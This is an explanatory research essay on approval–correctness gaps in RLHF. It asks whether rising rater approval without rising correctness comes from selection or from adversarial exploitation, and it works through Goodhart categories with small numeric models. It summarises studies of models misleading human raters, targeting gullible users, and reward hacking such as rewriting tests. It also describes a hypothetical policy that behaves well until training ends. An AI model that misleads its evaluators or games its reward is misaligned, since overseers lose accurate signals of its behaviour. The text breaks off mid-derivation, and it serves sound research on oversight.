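# Approval–Correctness Gaps During Feedback Training: Adversarial Exploitation or Regressional Goodhart

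## What is an approval–correctness gap, and how is it tracked during training?

An approval–correctness gap is the difference between how often human raters judge a language model's answers correct and how often the answers are correct. If raters accept 60 answers in 100 and an answer key confirms 50, the gap is 10 percentage points. The gap matters most for models trained on human ratings, because this training raises approval directly and correctness only through approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models this way, and approval rose while correctness barely changed. It is much harder to determine whether a model with such a gap has learned to fool people than whether the gap exists.

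### Training on human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a model toward goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as "give a helpful answer". Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. First, developers take a model that has learned to continue text from the internet and fine-tune it on sample questions and answers until it responds to requests instead of continuing them. The result is the starting model. Next, human raters indicate which answers are better, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Finally, the language model answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

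Raters usually compare two answers because people find it easier to compare answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The standard statistical model gives every answer $y$ a hidden score $r(y)$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at $\sigma(r(A) - r(B))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding five points to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. Reward model scores therefore have no natural zero, which matters for measuring gaps.

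The language model in the third step is called the policy. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over all the answers it might give. Developers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during training. To track a gap, researchers have two or more checkpoints answer the same questions, collect new ratings that are not used in training, and check the same answers against an independent standard. Wen and colleagues used the simplest version, measuring once before RLHF and once after.

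RLHF is no longer the only training a model receives after its initial training. Lambert describes it as one of several components, another of which is reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer. Approval drives the training only where people, or a model of their judgments, supply the score.

### Three rewards and two links

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that are easy to run together under the word "reward".

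The first, $R^*$, is whether the answer is correct, which is what the developers want. Wen and colleagues' question-answering task uses QuALITY, a dataset of questions about long passages, in which three to five people working without a time limit settled each correct choice. Their programming task uses APPS, a set of coding problems, and counts a program as correct only if it passes all of the problem's unit tests, which average 34 per problem. The second quantity, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the judgment of a person with limited time. Raters had three minutes for a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and ten minutes for a program. The third, $R^{\text{train}}$, is the automatic score that training raises, used because it would be too expensive to pay people to read every answer a model produces in training. This score usually comes from a reward model, but there were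 too few human evaluations to train one for programming. Wen and colleagues instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest unit tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

The reward model imitates raters imperfectly, so training can raise $R^{\text{train}}$ without a matching rise in $R^{\text{human}}$. Raters also miss some errors, so training can raise $R^{\text{human}}$ without a matching rise in $R^*$.

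An approval–correctness gap arises when optimization goes past the point where raters' judgments match the truth, so the score rises and people approve, but the answers are still wrong. If optimization instead goes past the point where the reward model matches the raters, the score rises but people remain unimpressed. Wen and colleagues cite an older summarization model whose developers rewarded it for word overlap with reference summaries. It earned high scores with barely readable text, and anyone who looked at the text could see the problem. Wen and colleagues regard the approval–correctness gap as more harmful, because people cannot reject bad output that they have not recognized as bad. They also regard it as harder to produce, because the policy receives $R^{\text{train}}$ during training and never $R^{\text{human}}$, so whatever raises the automatic score must also win approval from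 people who took no part in training.

In their programming task, $R^{\text{train}}$ correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one human's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). True correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

The distinction also limits what we can conclude from the older literature. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tracked the gap between a "proxy" and a "gold" score over long stretches of optimization, and their curves are the usual illustration of this kind of failure. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human raters. The gap they measured is therefore between $R^{\text{train}}$ and a substitute for $R^{\text{human}}$, and doesn't involve errors by human raters.

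### The measures

Four shares describe what happens at a checkpoint:

- Approval is the share of the policy's answers that raters judge correct.
- Correctness, written $c$, is the share that are right by the independent standard.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that raters approve.
- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that raters approve.

The size of the gap depends partly on convention. Raters in Wen and colleagues' study gave a confidence of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% that the output was correct, and only figures above 50% counted as approval, so an unsure rater counted as disapproving. Lowering the cutoff would raise approval, and therefore the gap, with no change in the model. The measure of correctness also depends partly on convention. QuALITY's answer key, for example, is itself a vote among people who took more time. In *Optimizing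 the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a framework paper on this family of problems, Wahi (2026) calls true reward an idealization and says studies should state what their independent evaluation measures.

A further quantity measures how far training has gone. KL divergence compares the trained policy $\pi$ with the starting model $\pi_0$ on a prompt $x$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\right]$$

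KL divergence is the average difference between the log-probabilities that the trained policy and the starting model assign to an answer, estimated over many answers drawn from the trained policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical policies are 0 nats apart, and an answer that training has made ten times as likely contributes 2.3 nats each time it is drawn. RLHF commonly uses KL divergence to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. In the objective that Liu and colleagues give, training maximizes the reward minus a constant times the KL divergence. A gap can also be tracked against KL divergence instead of the number of training steps, and Gao and colleagues plot their scores this way.

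Best-of-n optimizes without any training by drawing $n$ answers from a fixed model and keeping the one with the highest rating. It is a useful comparison because it can return only what the starting model already writes. Gao and colleagues give its KL divergence from the starting model as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which Wahi, citing later work, treats as an upper bound. The KL is at most 0.6 nats for the best of 4 answers, about 6 for the best of 1,000, and about 10 for the best of 60,000. Two methods can reach the same KL while putting different amounts of pressure on the rating. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further in KL than best-of-n does for a similar effect. A policy can also drift in ways that change neither the rating nor the correctness of its answers. KL is therefore good for ordering the checkpoints of one run, but it is a poor way to compare methods.

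### Why the change matters, and the two components with it

Raters also misjudge the starting model. If they were lenient from the outset, a gap of 15 points after training might have been 15 points before it, in which case training didn't widen it. Wahi therefore separates the gap at a checkpoint from its growth since the starting policy, $g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)$, and calls only the growth "amplification". Subtracting the starting value also removes some of the arbitrariness of a cutoff like the 50% rule, if the rule stays the same throughout.

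Approval and correctness can be subtracted directly because they are on the same scale, each being a share of the same answers. Reward model scores have no common scale, so Gao and colleagues had to shift each model's scores to make the starting policy average zero before comparing them.

The growth of the gap is not enough to report alone, and Wahi insists on reporting approval and correctness alongside it. The same growth can come from runs that are not equally worrying. The gap might grow by 10 points because approval rises by 10 while correctness stays flat, or because correctness falls by 10 while approval stays flat. It might also grow by 10 points because approval rises by 30 and correctness by 20, in which case the model has improved considerably.

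### What the gap is made of

Every answer that raters approve is either right or wrong. Right answers make up a share $c$ of the total and raters approve a fraction TPR of them; wrong answers make up $1-c$ and raters approve a fraction FPR of those. Hence

$$\text{approval} = \text{TPR} \cdot c + \text{FPR}\,(1-c)$$

and subtracting $c$ from both sides gives

$$\text{gap} = \text{FPR}\,(1-c) - (1-\text{TPR})\,c$$

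The first term is the wrong answers that raters approve, and the second is the right answers that they reject. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) both derive the approval equation for language-model judges. The algebra holds for any judge that answers yes or no.

The gap can be zero even when raters make many mistakes, because wrongly approved answers offset wrongly rejected ones. Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers are right, and raters approve 70% of the right ones (350) and 30% of the wrong ones (150). Approval and correctness are both 50%, so the gap is zero, but the raters have misjudged 300 answers. Now suppose training makes right answers easier to recognize, perhaps because the model explains itself more clearly, and TPR rises to 0.9. Raters then approve 450 right answers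 and the same 150 wrong ones. Approval rises to 60% and the gap widens to 10 points, even though raters approve no more wrong answers than before and make fewer mistakes overall (200 instead of 300).

The same 10 points appear if TPR stays at 0.7 and the share of wrong answers that raters approve rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The table compares these cases, along with one in which the raters' error rates stay fixed and only the model gets worse.

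| Case | Correctness | TPR | FPR | Approval | Gap | Answers misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 50% | 0 | 30% |
| Right answers easier to recognize | 50% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 60% | +10 | 20% |
| Wrong answers harder to catch | 50% | 0.7 | 0.5 | 60% | +10 | 40% |
| Fewer right answers, same error rates | 40% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 46% | +6 | 30% |

Approval and correctness are identical in the second and third rows, so you have to look at FPR and TPR separately to tell whether the raters' position improved or deteriorated.

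The last row reflects a general property of the formula. For fixed error rates, the gap shrinks as correctness rises, reaches zero at $c = \text{FPR}/(\text{FPR} + 1 - \text{TPR})$, and turns negative beyond that. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with an FPR of 0.3 and a TPR of 0.9, the same rates as in the second row, which overrates models below 75% correctness and underrates those above it.

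FPR and TPR depend on both the judge and the answers, so they need to be measured again at each checkpoint. Using the starting model's rates to infer correctness from approval at later checkpoints can give a badly wrong estimate. In the second row of the table, those rates turn an approval of 60% into an estimated correctness of $(0.6 - 0.3)/(0.7 - 0.3)$, or 75%, when the true figure is still 50%. Fiedler shows that error rates do shift in this way between models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the same AI judge had a TPR minus FPR of 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for another's.

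The false positive rates that Wen and colleagues report cannot be used directly in the identity, which requires the rate over all the wrong answers at a checkpoint. They compute theirs only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which keeps the comparison on the same questions. (Their printed definition has $R^{\text{train}}$ where the human verdict belongs.)

### Two explanations for a widening gap

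Suppose someone has done all of this properly, and the gap has grown because raters now approve a larger share of the wrong answers. One explanation is that, over many rounds of trial and reward, the policy has learned to exploit what raters miss. It now adds features that get wrong answers approved, such as invented statistics, where they will work.

The other explanation is selection, which requires no such skill. The starting model already produced some wrong answers that people tend to accept. A rating is part quality and part error, so any procedure that favors highly rated answers will select for both. A firm that hires by interview ends up with people who are good at the job and people who are good at interviews, even if no applicant ever studied the interviewers. On this view, training selected among the model's answers in the same way, and best-of-n, which selects answers without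 training the model, could have produced the same kind of gap. Under either explanation, approval and the false positive rate can rise while correctness stays flat, so the curves alone aren't enough to tell which process occurred.

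## What would make a widening gap adversarial?

The terms "regressional" and "adversarial" come from a classification of the ways Goodhart's law can operate. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law in 1975, after central banks had turned monetary measures that tracked inflation into targets. In most cases the measure then stopped tracking inflation (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020, *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*). In its popular version, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, but this doesn't explain why. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed at least four separate mechanisms in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), and Manheim and Garrabrant worked them out more formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (2018). Both texts start with a person who has a goal they cannot observe directly and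 a measure, or proxy, that they can. For a model trained on ratings, the goal is a correct answer and the measure is a rater's verdict.

### Four mechanisms, with raters

Regressional Goodhart needs nothing except error. In the simplest model the measure $M$ equals the goal $G$ plus independent noise:

$$M = G + \varepsilon$$

An answer with an unusually high rating is probably good, but the rater probably also erred in its favor, so its quality is predictably lower than its rating suggests. If a rater skims and overlooks a wrong date in one answer but catches a similar mistake in another, anyone who keeps the best-rated answers will tend to keep the overlooked mistake. Fresh raters won't repeat purely random slips, so an approval–correctness gap measured on fresh ratings comes from persistent errors, which go with some feature of the answer and which most raters repeat. Garrabrant calls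 regressional Goodhart the most benign of the four kinds of Goodhart effect and the hardest to avoid. Someone who faces only this kind should still pick the highest-rated answer, but expect it to be worse than its rating suggests.

Answer length illustrates causal Goodhart. People who know a lot about a subject tend to have more to write, so length and quality go together, and a rater short of time may treat length as a sign of quality. Training that makes answers longer without making the model better informed raises the ratings but not the quality. Gao and colleagues use this example for a reward model, with informativeness as the common cause of length and quality. The *Goodhart Taxonomy* says that causal Goodhart goes away when you only choose among existing cases instead of creating high-scoring ones. A teacher who picks the longest of ten essays will probably get a fairly well-informed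 one, but telling a student to write twice as much probably won't produce one.

By that standard, it is unclear whether training on ratings can produce causal Goodhart at all. Gao and colleagues speak of "selecting" on length, and they expect causal Goodhart to look just like regressional Goodhart in their experiments. Manheim and Garrabrant would classify a mistake made while selecting as regressional or extremal and keep "causal" for interventions. A training update is partly selection and partly intervention, since it favors the longer answers among those the policy has just written and thereby makes the policy write longer answers in the next batch.

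Ratings can also be reliable for the range of answers on which they have been tried and fail beyond it, which is extremal Goodhart. Suppose raters have three minutes, which is enough to check an answer containing two quotations from a passage. If training then produces answers with twelve quotations, raters can't check them all in time and fall back on their general impression. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime and compare it to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can tolerate. They distinguish it from a rule that was always too simple but fitted the original data. For example, a reward model that has learned "longer is better" from answers of ordinary length will keep giving high scores to answers that are far too long. Gao and colleagues report this problem in some of their other experiments.

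Unlike these mechanisms, adversarial Goodhart requires an opponent. This is an agent that wants something other than your goal, knows which measure you use, and arranges for whatever serves its own purpose to score well. A freelancer who is paid for each approved answer and has noticed that raters never open the citations may start inventing them. Thomas and Uminsky describe how English hospitals responded to targets for emergency waiting times. Some made patients wait in queues of ambulances, and some put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds.

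The regressional, causal and extremal kinds of Goodhart failure are defined by how the relation between measure and goal fails, while the adversarial kind is defined by who makes it fail. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* tentatively raises this as an objection, and also complains that the adversarial category is too broad to be of much use. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the categories overlap. Their adversary can push cases into an extreme region, intervene on causes, or aggravate the regressional error that is always present. On their definitions, a single gap can be both regressional and adversarial.

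### What counts as an adversary

Garrabrant's adversary has a goal of its own and knows about the proxy. His AI example is the treacherous turn, in which a system does what people want until it has the power to take over, then does what it wants. A model that had merely picked up a habit of writing persuasive nonsense would not come close to meeting this definition.

Manheim and Garrabrant lower the bar by splitting the category. In "adversarial misalignment" the agent already has its own goal and exploits its knowledge of the measure. In a "cobra effect" the person in charge creates the problem by offering an incentive. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, about British authorities in India who paid for dead cobras and found that people had begun breeding them. In the formal version, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the measure:

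$$G_A^{\text{new}} = G_A^{\text{old}} + M$$

Training on ratings resembles the cobra case because the developers supply the incentive, which is the rating. However, cobra breeders wanted money before anyone offered a bounty, whereas a starting model may have no earlier goal to which the rating is added. If $G_A^{\text{old}}$ is zero, the formula describes an agent that pursues approval for its own sake, but we cannot use it to determine whether a given policy is such an agent or only a distribution over answers that happen to score well.

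Gao and colleagues use "adversarial Goodhart" for cases where the policy "actively manipulates the proxy". They did not expect to see it, because they thought their models (the largest policy had 6 billion parameters) were not powerful enough to do it. They based this on the models' abilities, not on any test for manipulation. They also warned that their fitted curves might stop holding once models became capable of manipulation, so the curves can't be used to argue that stronger models do not manipulate.

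*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses "adversarial" in another sense, for a training arrangement in which one model, the Hacker, looks for exploits and another, the Auditor, screens for them. The engineers build this adversary on purpose, so its existence is not evidence of what ordinary training produces. Wen and colleagues avoid the word and call their own finding "unintended" sophistry. "Unintended" refers to the developers, who used a standard training method and did not set out to make a misleading model. It leaves open whether anything in the policy corresponds to an intention.

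### Four claims of rising strength

People who call a widening gap adversarial may be making any of these claims:

- **Missed errors.** A larger share of the policy's wrong answers contain errors that raters miss.
- **Targeting.** The policy misleads where cues mark a rater as likely to miss the error, and behaves well elsewhere.
- **Adaptation.** The policy adjusts to rater weaknesses that were absent from its training.
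- **A goal of its own.** The policy misleads as a means to something it pursues apart from approval.

The claim about missed errors means that the false positive rate has risen, which is what Wen and colleagues set out to measure. It describes answers and raters together and attributes very little to the policy. It could be true if training made all answers more assertive, both right and wrong.

Targeting also makes misleading content depend on what the prompt reveals about the rater, so changing that information while keeping the question fixed should make the content appear or disappear. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) reports this pattern with simulated users. The trained models encouraged harmful plans when a user's background suggested gullibility and gave proper advice to everyone else. The paper compares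 this result to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model and that a trigger activates, although here there was no attacker. The cue need not describe a person. A policy that invented quotations only when the passage was too long to check in the time allowed would also be targeting, because the passage's length indicates what the rater will miss.

Suppose a coding model is trained with raters who never run its programs. New raters then run every program, but only on small inputs, and the prompt includes this information. A policy that has learned a fixed set of tricks will keep using them, while a policy that adapts will start writing programs that fail only on large inputs, although nobody rewarded it for that.

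The policies of Wen and colleagues misled people who took no part in training. This need not mean the policies adapted, because carrying a habit over to new people is easier than adapting to new weaknesses. Wen and colleagues expect the automatic reward to inherit the flaws of human judgment. Their programming reward shared the raters' reliance on simple tests, so that weakness was already present during training.

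The claim that the policy has a goal of its own is the closest to Garrabrant's original definition. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes how a policy could come to have one. A search process might find a solution that is itself an optimizer with a different objective. If that optimizer also recognized the process selecting it, it could score well just to survive, while watching for signs that training had ended. The policy would then seek approval only as long as approval served its own objective.

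Each of these claims attributes more to the policy than the last, but the gap does not grow correspondingly. Suppose a policy targets gullible raters perfectly, but those raters judge only 2% of its wrong answers. Even if they go from rejecting all of those answers to approving all of them, the overall false positive rate rises by only 2 percentage points. A policy with a goal of its own might produce no gap during training, since an adversary waiting for the test to end has an incentive to answer correctly until then. A large gap may result only from raters missing errors.

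*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead grades exploitation by what the policy exploits. The lowest level is surface features such as length and flattery. The next is shortcuts in reasoning, such as a guessed answer with an invented derivation, followed by the evaluator and finally the environment, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests. The paper places the change that matters here at the evaluator level, where the policy treats the judge as an object it can manipulate. Yet it also lists "blind-spot exploitation" at that level, and a policy can exploit a blind spot without representing the judge. Confident wrong answers that raters tend to approve could count as either surface or evaluator exploitation, depending on how one describes them. The grading is good for sorting kinds of damage, but it doesn't distinguish a policy that targets the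 judge from one whose errors the judge misses.

### Selection can produce targeting

Evidence for selection is not always evidence against adversarial exploitation. Selection is the process by which training makes highly rated answers more likely, while targeting is a property that the policy may have at the end of that process. If different prompts come with different raters, selection will favor different answers for each rater.

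Suppose a starting model gives an honest answer 95% of the time and a flattering false one 5% of the time, whoever is asking. Credulous users approve 80% of the false answers and 40% of the honest ones. Careful users approve 10% of the false answers and 60% of the honest ones. In each round, a crude form of training multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by its approval rate, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 100%.

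With credulous users, the odds of a false answer double every round. They start at 1 to 19 and reach 32 to 19 after five rounds, when 63% of the answers are false. With careful users, the odds shrink by a factor of six every round, and after five rounds fewer than one answer in 100,000 is false. Although each round only favored answers that people had approved, the resulting policy misleads credulous users while being honest with careful ones.

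The example makes this too easy by treating the two groups separately. A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it has to learn the cue that separates the groups, and it might learn to flatter everybody instead. Experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that a network can learn such a cue. They collected simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down verdicts, retrained the model on them and repeated the cycle, relying only on random sampling to find behavior that earned better verdicts. The model learned to target gullible users even when they made up just 2% of all users. The cue was probably easy to find, however, because the researchers had another model write gullibility into those users' backgrounds.

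Best-of-n sampling can tailor answers to raters even without any training. If users each pick their favorite of 100 answers, credulous users will often pick false and flattering ones, while careful users will usually pick honest ones. The tailoring stops when users stop choosing, because the model hasn't changed, whereas a trained policy keeps tailoring its answers in conversations where nobody is rating.

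Demski and Garrabrant extend the point to agents with goals. They argue that when a search covers a large and rich enough space, some elements of that space will implement adversarial strategies, and a search for high scores may find them. They cite evolution, which selects for reproduction but has produced animals that want many other things. This argument shows only that selection could, in principle, make all four claims true. Demski and Garrabrant don't estimate how much training that would take, and they expect the adversarial kind to appear last as optimization gets stronger, after the regressional, causal and extremal kinds.

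The original contrast reduces to two separate questions. The first is whether reweighting the starting model's own answers by their ratings would reproduce the approval and correctness that training produced. The second is whether the policy's misleading answers depend on cues about the rater. The answer to both can be yes, as the example of the two groups of users shows. A failure to reproduce the results by reweighting would not show that the policy is adversarial, because training may have led the policy to answers that the starting model would almost never write and that raters cannot judge properly. That would be extremal Goodhart without an adversary.

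### Where to draw the line

The main reason to reserve "adversarial" for the stronger claims is that regressional and adversarial gaps call for different remedies. For a regressional gap, the *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends a measure that correlates better with the goal, or a second measure with independent errors to help estimate the true value. Against an adversary, it suggests little beyond keeping the measure secret, which it expects to fail against a superintelligent opponent. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* likewise treats regressional and extremal effects as mistakes of over-optimization that people should be able to avoid. Calling every rise in the false positive rate adversarial may therefore lead people to choose the wrong remedy. It also seems absurd, because it implies that a fixed model becomes an adversary when somebody keeps only its best-rated answers.

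On the other hand, nobody can read a goal directly off a neural network, so a definition that requires one may never apply to anything. Work on deception has faced the same difficulty. Park and colleagues, in *AI Deception* (2023), count a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs to promote some outcome other than the truth. They do not require a goal of producing false beliefs, because in the cases they collect, those beliefs are too closely related to what the system's training promoted to be a coincidence. A later survey, also titled *AI Deception* (2025), likewise defines deception without reference to intentions, by whether the system's signals produce false beliefs and actions that benefit it. Observers can check whether a system meets a functional definition like these. Such a definition also keeps attention on the rater, who is equally misled whether or not the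 policy had a goal.

These definitions are too broad. If high reward counts as the benefit, any wrong answer that wins approval in training qualifies, and the word no longer distinguishes the explanations that people are trying to tell apart. A definition labelled functional may also still require intention. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates a definition in which the deceiver "intentionally" causes the target's decision, then says the definition depends on observable behavior instead of mental states. Its own version for algorithms replaces intention with a more useful condition, that the algorithm must not operate as though the false proposition were true. This condition excludes mistakes, such as when a model picks the wrong answer about a passage because it misread it, even if its argument convinces the rater. It can still cover a model that gives the right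 answer when asked plainly but the wrong one when a rater is likely to prefer it.

Targeting seems the best criterion for calling a gap adversarial. It is a pattern of behavior, so researchers can identify it without taking a view on the policy's goals. Neither random error nor a general drift toward confident prose counts as targeting. But by this criterion, ordinary selection can produce an adversarial policy, and calling a policy adversarial leaves open whether it has any goal of its own.

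## How much gap can selection alone produce?

Suppose the quality $Q$ of a model's answers to a prompt follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Raters perceive quality with an error $E$ that follows the same distribution and is independent of $Q$, so the rating is $M = Q + E$. Before selection, the average rating and average quality are both 0, so there is no gap. If we draw ten answers and keep the one with the highest rating, its rating averages 2.18 and its quality 1.09, a gap of 1.09. With 100 answers, the averages are 3.55 and 1.77, so the gap grows to about 1.77 even though the selected answer is also better.

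Half of the winner's rating is quality because quality accounts for half of the variation in ratings. Gao and colleagues give the general formula. When both averages are zero,

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid M = m] = m \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(Q)}{\text{Var}(Q) + \text{Var}(E)}$$

The gap depends heavily on how accurate the raters are. If their errors were half as large, the highest-rated of ten answers would have a rating of 1.72 and a quality of 1.38, a gap of only 0.34. If their errors were twice as large, the figures would be 3.44 and 0.69, a gap of 2.75. In each case, the quality of the selected answer keeps rising as one draws more answers, although it can fall if very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

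### Transient noise and persistent error

This calculation assumes that the raters who measure the gap make the same errors as the raters whose scores decided the selection. If the error is transient, fresh raters make new errors that average zero. They give the best of ten answers an average rating of 1.09, which is its true quality, so they find no gap. If half of the error variance is persistent and half is transient, fresh raters find half the original gap, which is 0.54 for the best of ten and 0.89 for the best of 100.

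With yes-or-no verdicts, random errors no longer average to zero. Suppose every rater has a 70% chance of approving any right answer and a 30% chance of approving any wrong one, regardless of the answer's other features. A model that is right half the time then has 50% approval and no gap. Selecting answers in proportion to their approval raises correctness to 70%, but fresh raters approve only 58% of the selected answers, a gap of −12 points. Every wrong answer is equally likely to be approved, so the false positive rate stays at 30% however strong the selection. Transient noise can leave approval above correctness on a yes-or-no scale, but selecting on that noise cannot widen the gap.

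A reward model can make transient noise persist. If it is trained on too few comparisons, it may score a phrase highly because one distracted rater happened to like an answer containing it. It will then reward the phrase every time the policy writes it. The training score rises, but approval from new raters doesn't, because they don't favor the phrase.

People do share some errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed five language models to sound either authoritative or unsure when answering requests. Crowdworkers, who could not see these instructions, marked factual errors in the answers and could use Google and Wikipedia to check facts. The researchers then checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

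| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Sound unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |

By the researchers' count, authoritative answers contained errors about twice as often as hesitant ones, but crowdworkers found errors in authoritative answers less than a third as often as in hesitant ones. The crowdworkers' count was more than half of the researchers' count for hesitant answers and less than a tenth for authoritative ones. If crowdworkers had been careless at random, they would have missed a similar share of errors whatever the tone. The pattern was similar for repetition, which crowdworkers found in 1.2% of authoritative answers and the researchers found in 10.5%.

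Hosking and colleagues concede that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased. The hesitant answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Because the researchers imposed the tone, the experiment shows how raters react to assertiveness but not how much assertiveness varies among a model's ordinary answers to one prompt, and selection can only act on that variation. Assertiveness and overall quality, scored by separate raters, had a correlation of 0.68. A correlation that high would let selection strongly favor assertive answers, but it might arise partly because better answers sound more assertive.

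The evidence in Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, is more mixed. They looked for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once in two collections of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where someone had given identical answers to identical prompts scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. This is transient noise, and fresh raters would average much of it away. (The 44 cases can't tell us how common it is, because Ghafouri and colleagues chose them for being inconsistent.)

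In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, less consistent raters tended to give lower harm ratings. Raters with above-median inconsistency gave ratings 13.19 points lower than the others did, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings was −0.65. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. New raters from the same pool would presumably include the same share of lenient people, so averaging over more raters would not remove this bias.

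Even so, bias alone is not enough to widen a gap through selection. Wahi points out that a score equal to the true reward plus a constant ranks every answer correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. Persistent error matters when it favors some answers over others. Ghafouri and colleagues also have no answer key, so the lenient raters may have been right. The experiment on assertiveness is better evidence about selection, because it ties the error to a feature of the answer and measures it against a more careful check.

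### When wrong answers look right

When answers are simply right or wrong, a model's output can be sorted into three types: correct answers, of which raters approve 80%; plain errors, of which they approve 20%; and hidden errors, which look just like correct answers and so are also approved 80% of the time. Multiplying each type's frequency by its approval rate and rescaling the results to sum to 100% increases both correct answers and hidden errors by a factor of four relative to plain errors.

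The table applies this to a strong model that is right half the time and a weak one that is right a tenth of the time. The "limit" rows show what happens if selection continues until no plain errors remain.

| Model | Correct / plain / hidden | Approval | Gap | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, at the start | 50 / 40 / 10 | 56% | +6 | 32% |
| Strong, after selection | 71 / 14 / 14 | 71% | 0 | 50% |
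| Strong, limit | 83 / 0 / 17 | 80% | −3 | 80% |
| Weak, at the start | 10 / 80 / 10 | 32% | +22 | 27% |
| Weak, after selection | 25 / 50 / 25 | 50% | +25 | 40% |
| Weak, limit | 50 / 0 / 50 | 80% | +30 | 80% |

The same raters and the same selection rule close the gap in one model and widen it in the other. To see why, let $s$ be the share of answers that look right, whether or not they are, and let $\rho$ be the fraction of those that really are right. Then

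$$\text{gap} = 0.2 + (0.6 - \rho)\,s$$

Selection increases $s$ but cannot change $\rho$, because correct answers and hidden errors gain equally from it. The gap therefore widens if $\rho$ is below 0.6, the difference between the two approval rates, and narrows if $\rho$ is above 0.6. Selection thus narrows the gap for the strong model, whose $\rho$ is 0.83, and widens it for the weak model, whose $\rho$ is 0.5.

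On a question that the model never answers correctly, $\rho$ is zero. If 90% of the model's answers are plain errors and 10% are hidden ones, raters initially approve 26% of all its answers. Continued selection pushes approval toward 80% while correctness stays at zero, so the gap grows by 54 points. In this example, selection can produce the largest gaps on the hardest questions, because there are no correct answers for it to favor over the convincing wrong ones.

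The false positive rate rises in both models because selection removes the errors that raters catch and keeps those they miss. No individual answer has become more convincing, and neither model is targeting anyone, since the selection rule never used information about who would rate an answer. The gap can shrink even while raters become more likely to approve a wrong answer. This happens with the strong model, whose wrong answers are now as likely to be approved as rejected.

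### The covariance identities

Multiplying by approval rates only crudely approximates training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives exact formulas for how much selection changes a feature of a model's answers. The paper is about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated belief even when it is false, but the formulas apply to any feature that can be scored.

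They start with the usual RLHF objective of reward minus a constant times KL divergence. Writing the constant as $1/\beta$ makes a larger $\beta$ mean stronger optimization. If the policy could be any distribution over answers, the best one would be

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x}$$

In this ideal case, training is a gradual form of selection. It multiplies the probability of each of the starting model's answers by a weight that depends only on the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities. Wahi distinguishes concentrating a fixed model's output on high-scoring answers from adaptation, in which developers repeatedly revise the model against an unchanged scorer. Here both can produce the same distribution, because multiplying by $e^{r}$ twice is the same as multiplying by $e^{2r}$ once. The number of training rounds is therefore not, by itself,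 evidence of anything beyond selection.

For any bounded quantity $g$, the change from the starting model is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\; e^{\beta r}\right)$$

- $g$ is any number one can attach to an answer, such as 1 for a hidden error and 0 for everything else. The left-hand side is then the change in the share of hidden errors.
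- $e^{\beta r}$ is the weight that optimization gives the answer. It grows exponentially with the reward.
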